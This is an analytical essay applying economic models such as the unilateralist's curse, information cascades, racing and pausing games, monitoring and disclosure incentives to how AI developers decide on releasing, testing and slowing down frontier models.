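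Petersen's example has 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. In equilibrium, a person with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. His formulas imply that the group makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases, compared with 25% for one person deciding alone and less than 2% for a majority vote. The reply does correct the claim that disaster becomes certain in a large group. In this example, the chance that someone takes a harmful action levels off at about 42% as the number of people grows, instead of rising towards 100%.

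Bostrom and colleagues also considered rational restraint, calculating how positive an estimate should be before anyone acts on it. They assumed that good and bad actions are equally common and that true values typically differ from zero by about as much as the estimates err. The threshold is then 0.54 for each of two actors and 1 for each of four. If four actors use a threshold of 1 instead of acting on any positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them takes an action with a true value of −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But they doubt that people can do this in practice, because the calculation is hard and real consequences seldom reduce to a single number.

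The evidence on this is mixed. Petersen cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that oil companies in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse very well. He also cites Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), who found that individual jurors in experiments responded to the strategic logic of unanimous verdicts, though the theory predicted the juries' decisions less well. AI developers have had less practice than oil companies. They would also need to know how many rivals had tested a similar model, and whether those rivals had decided to hold or hadn't finished.

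A more basic reason to doubt that the reply covers commercial releases is that it assumes a developer's choice makes no difference once somebody else has acted. A company that sells its own model earns money from it, and bears the losses from its failures, whether or not a rival has launched. If its payoff depends only on its own release, it has no reason to focus on the case in which the others hold back, and releasing at 2.4% is its best choice given what it knows. The reply is more convincing for actions that need doing only once, such as publishing a dangerous technique.

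The assumption of independent errors also matters, because developers may use similar benchmarks and miss the same things. In the earlier example of five actors and an action worth −1, suppose that half of the variance in each estimate comes from an error that all five share. The chance that at least one of them acts falls from 58% to 41%, because they tend to be right or wrong together. But the chance that their *average* estimate is wrong rises from about 1% to 10%, which makes pooling much less useful.

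Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, compare several remedies for a group of five and find that a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. They also discuss who should get a vote. If only those able to take the action can vote, the result may lean towards action, because people who judged it harmful may never have acquired the means. This seems a serious problem for AI, where a vote among leading developers would leave out everyone who had decided not to build such systems, as well as most of the people at risk. They also concede that many advances now seen as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. They suggest that cases where such defiance did harm may be less memorable, or that past societies were so deferential that some rashness was useful.

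### Reading a rival's release

Developers have commercial reasons to keep test results private. They can see what their rivals launch, but this can be a poor substitute for seeing the results. Suppose that developers A, B and C from the opening example decide in turn, that each cares only about its own payoff, and that each will release if it puts the probability of danger below 20%. A's test result is clear, while B's and C's tests raised alarms.

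A's test is clear, so A puts the chance of danger at 2.4% and releases. B's test raises an alarm, which on its own implies a 47% chance of danger, but B infers from A's launch that A's test was clear. Combining the two results gives 16%, so B releases too. C knows that B would have released whatever its test had found, since a second clear result would only have strengthened the case for release. C therefore learns nothing from B's launch. C combines its own alarm with A's clear result, also arrives at 16%, and releases. All three have launched a model that is 61% likely to be dangerous on the pooled evidence, although each of them reasoned correctly. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

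B's inference depends on A being careful. If A cared so little about harm that it would have launched even after an alarm, B would learn nothing from its release, and B's estimate would stay at 47%. If B thinks there is an even chance that A is this reckless, its estimate is 36%, and it does not launch. Even a 7% chance of recklessness is enough to keep B's estimate above 20%. Doubt about a rival's motives can therefore stop a cascade, but it also keeps developers from acting on evidence that really is reassuring.

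Observers can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because a careful developer with a clear result and a reckless one with an alarm both release. Someone who has run no tests of their own and starts with a 50% estimate that A is reckless should raise that estimate only to 55% after seeing the release, because a careful developer would have released 83% of the time. A long record would help, because a reckless developer's models would fail more often. But major releases are rare, and a company's priorities can change with its finances or leadership.

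Restraint can be just as ambiguous. A rival that hasn't launched may have found a danger, or it may be short of computing power.

### Why payments may not draw the evidence out

A regulator could try to obtain the missing evidence by setting fees and rewards that make honest reporting profitable. With private values, a well-known method is to have each party report what it knows and pay an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others. In the painting auction from the first section, the winner would pay the loser's valuation, since that is what the loser gives up by not getting the painting. Each collector's best strategy is then to state her true valuation, whatever the other does.

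Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that no such scheme generally exists when one party's information consists of more than one number and affects what the outcome is worth to others. An efficient outcome here is the option with the highest total value. The result holds even if the scheme can run at a loss and participation is compulsory.

An example adapted from their 1999 working paper shows the main obstacle. Suppose a dangerous model costs its developer 40 and outsiders 150. Developers X and Y differ in the revenue they would get from a launch and in their test results.

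| | Revenue from launch | Probability of danger | Expected value to the developer | Expected harm to outsiders | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2.5% | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| Y | 13 | 20% | 13 − 8 = 5 | 30 | −25 |

X should launch and Y should hold. But a launch is worth 5 to each, so they have the same reasons to accept or refuse any fee, reward or condition. Both will launch if the fee is below 5 and hold if it is above 5. At exactly 5 they are indifferent and might happen to choose correctly, but that fee would not separate a pair of developers who both value a launch at 4, or both at 6. The regulator can learn how much a developer values a launch, but not how much of that value comes from good test results and how much from expected profits. Observers face the same ambiguity when a rival releases a model.

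Asking for more detail doesn't solve the problem in general. Jehiel and Moldovanu also consider a party that has a separate piece of evidence about each option, which affects everybody's payoff from that option. Suppose a developer can deploy a model in hospitals or in banks, and its evidence about hospitals matters five times as much to society as to the developer, while its evidence about banks matters only twice as much. Any scheme that relies on the developer's self-interest must treat two combinations of evidence the same way if they give the developer the same strength of preference between hospitals and banks. But society weighs the evidence differently, so the best option for society may differ between those combinations. The scheme's choices can always match society's only if the two ratios happen to be equal.

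The ratios do match when values are private, or when each piece of evidence matters equally to everyone. Efficient schemes can also exist when each party's information is a single number, provided that the number most affects the same options for that party as for society. A regulator who already knew every developer's revenues might be close to this case.

Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that the parties' private information is statistically independent, which they call their most restrictive assumption. It doesn't hold when several developers test for the same danger, since a dangerous method makes each of their tests more likely to raise an alarm. A regulator could use this correlation by paying each developer according to how well its report fits the others'. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that such correlation makes efficient schemes possible in some cases, but note that the known schemes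 are unintuitive and may require unlimited payments. The theorem therefore shows that simple fees are unlikely to work perfectly, but it doesn't rule out every scheme for AI.

Delaying payments is another way around the impossibility result. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, points out that the result assumes parties cannot observe what the decision turned out to be worth to them. If they can, and payments can wait until then, an efficient scheme exists. In the example, a charge due only after harm would cost Y eight times as much as X in expectation, and so would separate them. This is harder to arrange for harms that nobody can trace to a model, or that are too large for any company to pay for.

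### Waiting for others to find the danger

When developers can see each other's failures, each may prefer to let somebody else go first. Economists study this as *strategic experimentation*, in which several parties decide how long to try something risky while learning from everyone's results. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner that may have come from lithium-ion batteries.

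In the simplest version of their model, each user can choose between an established machine with a known cost and a new one of unknown quality. The new machine is either good for everyone and never fails, or bad for everyone and breaks down at random times. One breakdown anywhere shows that it is bad, and all users go back to the old machine. As long as nothing breaks, everyone gradually becomes more optimistic about the new machine.

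Suppose the old machine costs 1 a year, a breakdown costs 40, and a bad machine breaks down once every ten years on average. Future costs count for 10% less with each year of delay. A user who ignored the value of learning would try the new machine only if the probability that it was bad were below 25%. A lone user who took learning into account would accept a probability of up to 40%, because they could switch back after a breakdown. Three cooperating users would accept up to 57%, because all three would learn from each trial.

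Three users acting separately fall short of this. In the symmetric equilibrium, they use the new machine fully up to a probability of 31%, then less and less, and not at all above 47%. Each bears the full loss from its own breakdowns but gets only part of the benefit of what they reveal, so it partly waits for the others. They still take more risk than a lone user would, because a period without breakdowns encourages the others to join in and produce more evidence.

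This last result depends on the kind of news. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study the opposite case, in which a success proves that the new option is good and the lack of one makes everyone more pessimistic. One of their examples is a group of health authorities trying out a new drug. The paper finds that in the symmetric equilibrium, the group stops at the same level of pessimism as a single authority would. Only a success would persuade the others to resume, and after a success there is nothing left to learn from their trials.

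Free information doesn't always help either. Keller and Rady find that in the range where the users in *Breakdowns* are partly waiting for each other, every user would turn down a small piece of free evidence about the new machine. The evidence would improve each user's own choices, but it would also change how much the others experiment, and on average the harm from that change would outweigh the benefit. More decisive evidence, such as a period of watching whether a machine breaks down, is still valuable.

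How these results apply to AI depends on what counts as an experiment. If it means costly safety testing, and the results become public, developers will probably do too little of it. If it means putting a new kind of system into use and seeing what goes wrong, the models predict too little use. But this assumes users bear all the costs of a breakdown. If each breakdown in the example also cost outsiders 120, society would do best to stop at a probability of 21%. The three users would still be experimenting at more than twice that probability, so their reluctance to go first would be helpful.

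The amount of waiting also depends on whether the parties can respond to each other's past behaviour. Both papers concentrate on equilibria in which each party bases its decisions only on the current probability of danger. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) shows that efficient equilibria exist if parties can also respond to what others have done, as long as results include some continuous noise and don't arrive only as rare events. Regular counts of minor incidents might meet this condition, but a catastrophe that happens at most once would not.

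In all these models, the parties see each other's results and gain nothing from being first. But AI developers can keep their near misses private, and their rivals then learn less by waiting. A developer that waits may also lose customers to one that doesn't, and it may not know how close its rivals are to launching.

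## Hidden progress: whether rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why such coordination is difficult.

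In the races with hidden capabilities described earlier, each developer chose its safety level once and never saw its rivals' choices. Real developers act over months and years and can respond to each other. Whether they can slow down together depends partly on how soon each finds out what the others are doing.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is still advancing, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology.

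If a firm stops developing its technology, it keeps the profits from what it already has. If it develops for a little longer, it raises all its later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. So if its rival makes no progress, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain per year is greater than the *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per year of further development. The firm's patience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

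Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10% a year. The hazard rate starts at 5% a year and doubles with each year of development, so it reaches 20% after two years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other stop immediately, no equilibrium goes beyond this point. The argument has two steps:

1. If one firm has stopped by the two-year mark, the other is the only one still creating danger. A further advance would now gain it less than the hazard costs it, so it stops too.
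2. If both firms are still active at the two-year mark, each knows that it can end the race by stopping, because its rival will see this and follow. The best it could hope for by continuing is that its rival stands still while it pulls ahead. Even that is no longer worth the risk, so it stops.

The first step also requires that an advance is worth no more, in percentage terms, against a weaker rival than against an equal one.

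The firms would still have done better to stop earlier. When both advance, each firm's profits grow by only 10% a year, so the best time for a joint stop is after one year, when the hazard rate is 10%. But if one firm stopped then, the other would continue, because it would gain 20% a year by doing so. Competition therefore prevents a joint stop until the two-year mark, after which each firm wants to stop if the other does and the remaining obstacle is coordination.

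A firm without a rival would also stop after two years here, because the percentage gain from an advance doesn't depend on the rival's position. Competition can push the technology further than a lone firm would if a close rival makes each advance more valuable, for instance because most customers switch to the best product.

### A rival that may not notice, or may never stop

The proof relies on each firm seeing when its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind as its rival keeps advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may also be equilibria in which both stop.

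In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. The hazard rate is constant and so high that if neither firm stopped, the race would last one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and it discounts future profits by 10% a year. Racing to the end is worth about 1.2 years of current profits, while a safe joint stop is worth 10 years, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh also show that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

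Doubt about the rival's character is a more serious problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy" and the ordinary profit-maximising type rational. A firm that stops beside a crazy rival loses ground and gets no safety in return. With an average delay of two years and the other numbers unchanged, their formulas give three zones of trust:

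| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms in the high-trust zone race forever. The limit is about 4% if each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational.

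Firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that its rival follows. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof protects a firm against a crazy rival but prolongs the danger if the rival is rational. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped shortens this delay, which makes waiting more tempting and stopping together harder to sustain. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

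More transparency can therefore do harm before it does good. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, stopping together is possible when the average delay is longer than about 28 months. When the delay is between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under 7 months.

This reversal happens only in a narrow range of beliefs about the rival. With these numbers, the chance that the rival is rational must be between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard rate is 60% a year instead of 100%, the range moves to between 34% and 42%, because stopping alone means a larger loss relative to the safety that a joint stop would bring. Because the range is narrow in both cases, the reversal is a reason for caution about partial transparency, but not a general argument for secrecy.

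*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that AI developers pause together after a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. This shared trigger would be most useful in the middle zone, where stopping together works only if both firms expect it. It would not be enough in the low-trust zone, where each firm would wait for proof that the other had stopped.

### Pausing and resuming

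*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If existing systems remained dangerous, a firm would face the current hazard whether or not it stopped, so only an *increase* in the hazard would discourage it from advancing. A severe but constant hazard would then not stop the race. If firms could resume development, threats to do so might support an earlier stop, but they might also support a longer race.

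Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, seems closer to this situation. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to a fixed maximum and change it at any time. A disaster becomes possible only once the more capable firm passes the safety threshold. This threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed below the firms' maximum. If the firms pause after it has been passed, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

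The paper compares two sets of strategies. Under *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. Under *pacing*, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at the same rate as safety. If they are level with each other but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind its rival develops at full speed, while the leader waits for it or continues to race, whichever is more profitable.

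The comparison is simplest when the hazard rate is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold. Suppose that two firms start level and exactly on the threshold. Let *k* be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race, *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed, and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. If both race, profits grow at *k*, but the chance of disaster acts like extra discounting. For each unit of current annual profit, joint racing is worth

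1/(*r* + *λ* − *k*).

If both pace, profits grow only at *gk*, but there is no danger, so joint pacing is worth

1/(*r* − *gk*).

Joint pacing is worth more when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*k*.

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and profits grow by 8% a year under joint racing, firms that pace themselves give up 4 percentage points of growth a year, so the cutoff is a hazard rate of 4% a year.

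The boundary between the middle and high regions depends on how the 8% arises. Suppose that a firm's own progress adds 12% a year to its profits and its rival's progress subtracts 4%. With a discount rate of 10%, the values in years of current profit are:

| Hazard rate | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7 | 25.0 | Low (below 4%): racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
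| 5% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Middle (4% to 6%): both are equilibria |
| 8% | 16.7 | 10.0 | High (above 6%): pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The upper boundary comes from the case where a firm is on the threshold and ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up half of its own 12% growth, or 6% a year, and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard rate is above 6%, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't, so a plan to race in every situation is no longer credible.

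The 4% cutoff comes from comparing what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. Below 4%, joint racing is worth more to each firm, so firms that start level will not keep pacing together. Either one could switch to racing and guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, because its rival could do no more than keep level with it.

Firms won't necessarily pace when the hazard rate is above 4%. At 5%, both prefer joint pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down alone, because it would lose ground and its rival would still carry the technology past the threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that firms can sustain pacing in the middle region by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. Racing is also an equilibrium there, and which one the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other.

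If capability is already too far above the threshold, even firms that follow the pacing strategies will race. In the example with a 5% hazard rate, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety would catch up in less than about 22 months. A longer pause would sacrifice too much growth, and their existing systems would be dangerous throughout.

Society may also want restraint when the firms don't. At a hazard rate of 3%, both firms do better when they both race, even though a disaster then becomes more likely than not within about 23 years. Better information about rivals would not resolve this conflict, because the firms and society have different aims. Cooperation between firms also doesn't always make the world safer. The paper finds that if each firm's own progress is profitable enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they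 would by pacing.

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the paper replaces *λ* with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### Progress inside the company

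*Cooperating against Catastrophe* first assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability. It then assumes that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed period before deploying it. The model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race until its hidden models are revealed before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development and the rival keeps pace with safety, a year of undetected racing puts the firm ahead by half a year of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up with a firm already at maximum speed. The longer models stay hidden, the larger this lead becomes and the more tempting it is to stop pacing.

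The longest lag the firms can tolerate depends strongly on how much a lead is worth. In the 5% case above, the paper's formula gives a maximum of nearly 11 years. If instead a firm's own progress adds 50% a year to its profits and its rival's progress subtracts 42%, the maximum falls to about 9 months, even though joint growth is still 8% and the cutoff is still 4%. A delay of a few months between training and release could therefore matter a great deal when firms mainly take customers from each other.

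The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Firms won't pace below the lower cutoff even with a very short lag, and pacing can be an equilibrium above the upper cutoff however long the lag is.

The assumption that AI models have no effect until they are deployed looks doubtful. Sambad English reports that Anthropic postponed the release of some advanced models and separately limited the internal use of one while testing continued. The company also planned to try waiting 14 days before letting newly trained models that advance its capabilities help develop their successors. If internal use is dangerous, firms have another reason for restraint, but a hidden model that speeds up research would make a secret lead more valuable.

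### More firms, uncertain danger and safety as a choice

Both papers model two firms, but AI has more competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies paused, they could therefore lose much of their lead fairly quickly.

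The argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if observation is immediate. The last active firm would stop, so the last two would stop, and so on. But doubts about whether every firm is rational probably grow with the number of firms. If each of three rivals has an independent 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all three are is only 73%, and the danger remains if even one firm never stops.

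The papers also assume that firms agree on the probability of a disaster (the hazard rate), even if they don't know exactly when one would happen. Suppose that one firm in the two-year example believes the hazard rate is half as high as the other firm does. It will want to continue until the end of the third year. Its more worried rival then has no reason to stop after two years, because stopping wouldn't end the danger and it would only fall behind. The less worried firm, though rational, decides how far both go. Sharing test results might help by bringing the firms' estimates together, which knowing each other's speed does not do.

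Finally, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats the speed of safety as fixed. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Companies can evidently put more effort into safety. If such moves raised safety's speed from 50% to 60% of the maximum, the cutoff in the worked case would fall from 4% to 3.2%, and pacing would be possible over a wider range. But as with safety testing, each company may do too little research that also benefits its rivals. Better protection against the theft of a company's own models would do less to raise a common threshold.

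The maximum speed of development may also change. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development. If the maximum speed doubled and safety progress stayed the same, profits would grow by 16% a year under racing and 4% under pacing, and the cutoff would rise from 4% to 12%. If safety progress doubled too, the cutoff would still rise to 8%. Firms lose more profit by slowing down when development is faster, so they would accept more danger before they preferred to slow down.

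### What an outside monitor could change

Companies can announce a pause, but their rivals may have no way to check it. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies argue that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI. They make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other.

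In *Racing to Ruin*, a monitor that confirmed when a firm had stopped would shorten the detection delay. If firms trusted each other's rationality, a shorter delay could only help. If they had serious doubts, a monitor somewhat faster than existing sources might prevent them from stopping together without being fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Continuous monitoring would avoid this problem better than an annual report, provided firms had at least a minimum of trust. In the example, firms that put the chance of a rational rival below about 5% would race however quickly they could learn that a rival had stopped. A monitor can observe that a rival is still training a model, but not whether it would stop if others did.

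In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a monitor would shorten the time a firm could race in secret. One example is an evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI systems, working inside a company and tracking its internal progress. The paper argues that firms could benefit from committing to reveal this progress before deployment. In the 9-month case above, a monitor that cut the lag from a year to a month would make pacing possible. Racing would still be an equilibrium, so the firms would also need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

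These results favour openness about capability more than models of one-off races do. In those models, a developer can cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks from a joint slowdown must expect its rival to respond, and the rival responds sooner if progress is visible.

Monitoring can help rivals slow down together only if the information reaches them. Hashim and colleagues report that California has proposed independent monitors for AI labs. If such a monitor reported only to the lab itself or to a regulator that took no action, competitors would still learn about a secret acceleration only when the new model came out.

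## Voluntary disclosure: why silence should reveal bad news, and why it may not

A developer can publish its own test results without waiting for a monitor or a regulator, and it has an obvious reason to do so if the results are good. An argument economists have made since the early 1980s implies that developers with bad results would then have to publish too, because readers would take silence as a sign of bad results. If this were right, developers would disclose most private information about safety without any law requiring it, and an external auditor would only need to check that published claims were true.

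### How silence unravels

Suppose a safety test gives every model a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. Developers can publish their true score or say nothing, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody published, customers would expect 60 from every model, so developers with 80 or 100 would do better by publishing. The average score among silent developers would then fall to 40, so developers with 60 would publish as well. That would leave an average of 30, so developers with 40 would also publish. Customers would then know that any silent developer has a score of 20. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

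Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that the argument works even if there is only one seller. In his example, the seller has boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label, so the seller does best to state the exact number. Grossman deliberately leaves out repeat business, since a seller who will never meet the buyer again has the most to gain from misleading them. Milgrom made a similar argument the same year. The argument implies that a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

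The argument has four premises:

1. Readers can check what the developer publishes, and publishing costs it nothing.
2. Readers know that the developer has a result.
3. Readers take silence as a sign of a bad result.
4. Readers can act on their conclusion in a way that matters to the developer.

If readers couldn't check the scores, a developer that scored 20 could claim 100, and readers would learn nothing from published scores. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A developer's claim that its model is safe is also too vague to test. A score on a named test is better, but only if outsiders can repeat the test or trust whoever ran it.

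Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to verify but whose failures are easy to see. A seller can then offer a warranty against failure, and buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality. Warranties seem less useful for AI systems that harm people other than their buyers, because those people can't claim on them.

### Results that may not exist

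Readers often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about facts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing.

Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that only half of developers have a result. Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no result, and their models would score 0.5 on average. Another 50*t* have a result below *t* and hide it, and their average score is *t*/2. The average across everyone who is silent is therefore

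(50 × 0.5 + 50*t* × *t*/2) / (50 + 50*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

A developer is indifferent when its own score equals this average. Setting the expression equal to *t* gives

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0,

so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers publish scores above 0.41 and hide the rest. Of the 100 developers, 71 are silent, and only 21 of those are hiding a result. Readers are right to be suspicious, but they can't tell which developers deserve it. They rate every silent model at 0.41, which is too low for the untested ones and too high for the rest.

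Making tests more common helps only gradually. If a share *q* of developers have a result, the cutoff is

√(1 − *q*) / [1 + √(1 − *q*)].

This is 0.24 when 90% have a result and 0.09 when 99% do. The worst scores, which matter most for safety, are disclosed last.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same structure to companies that sell risky products. They note that a company with no result would like to prove that it has none, to escape suspicion. They assume that a private auditor can't certify this because the auditor can't find out what the company knows, whereas the state can demand documents and take testimony under oath. An embedded assessor who can see a developer's records of test runs may be an exception. If the assessor could tell the public which tests had been run, the developer's silence would be more informative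 even if the scores stayed secret.

AI developers also run many tests on each model, which makes selective reporting easier. If a developer ran ten tests with independent scores evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and published only the best, it would report 0.91 on average. Readers could allow for this if they knew about all ten tests, but otherwise they would have no reason to.

### When publishing is costly

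Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs also stop the unravelling. Suppose readers know that every developer has a score, but publishing it costs the equivalent of 0.1 points. If developers with scores below *t* stay silent, readers rate them at their average, *t*/2. A developer with a score of *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, so scores below 0.2 stay hidden, a range twice as wide as the cost.

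The harm from disclosure may depend on what the developer found. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could also help attackers. Explaining a very good result may hurt the developer if rivals would copy the method behind it, and revealing a lead or a close race can change how rivals behave. Suppose a developer has a score of 0.9 but would lose the equivalent of 0.5 by publishing the evidence. It will stay silent if readers rate silent developers above 0.4. When some developers are silent for this reason, readers have less reason to treat silence as bad news, which benefits developers with poor results.

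Developers can reduce these drawbacks by publishing less detail. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when security prevents full publication, companies should at least report whether a model crossed a set threshold, and share the methods and results with government bodies. This protects sensitive details, but the public can't tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily.

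### How readers respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the sceptical inference in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who had to act either way. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld more tended to expect receivers to be more trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate. Hiding bad news was therefore at least partly a sensible response to overly trusting receivers.

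A small share of credulous readers can keep the worst results hidden. Suppose that every developer has a score between 0 and 1 and publishing is free. A fifth of readers assume a silent developer is average and rate its model at 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. If developers care about their average rating across all readers, scores below 0.17 stay hidden. If half of readers are credulous, the cutoff rises to 0.33.

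The role of feedback in the experiment is a reason for concern about AI. Laboratory players can learn within an hour what silence usually means, but an AI company's customers may have to wait years for a failure before they learn what its silence meant, and may never be able to trace that failure to the missing result. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand silence. For AI, a regulator could do this by publishing a list of standard tests and showing which developers have not reported results for each one.

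Even sceptical readers can't discipline a developer if they have no reason or no power to act. Polinsky and Shavell show this with *strict liability*, under which a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so the company loses nothing by staying silent. Its silence does no damage in their model, because the company includes the expected compensation in its price. Silence is more worrying when the product harms outsiders whom nobody compensates. Customers then have little reason to pay more for a safer model, and even a small cost of publishing may keep a developer quiet.

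### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

If developers don't disclose bad results voluntarily, a government could require them to publish whatever they find. But a developer that expects to have to publish a bad result may prefer not to look for one.

Suppose the developer from the first section, whose model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, can use the test from the section on common values for free. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Without the test, the developer releases the model, which gives the developer an expected gain of 5 and society an expected loss of 10. With the test, the developer releases the model only if there is no alarm. The developer's expected gain is then 7.3, and society's is 4.3.

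Now suppose publishing an alarm would cost the developer 20, because customers would lose trust in its other products and switch to rivals. The test raises an alarm 17% of the time, so testing under a duty to disclose has an expected cost of 3.4. The developer gains only 2.3 from knowing the result, so it is better off not testing.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
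|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Tests, and quietly holds after an alarm | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Duty to disclose any result | Releases without testing | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| Duty to test and disclose | Tests, and holds after a published alarm | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The duty to disclose makes society worse off than no duty, but only if publishing an alarm costs the developer more than about 13.5. If it costs less, the developer tests under all three rules. The example also assumes that nobody else can use the result. If rivals had trained models with the same method, a published alarm could stop them from releasing theirs too, and a duty to test and disclose would be clearly better than no duty.

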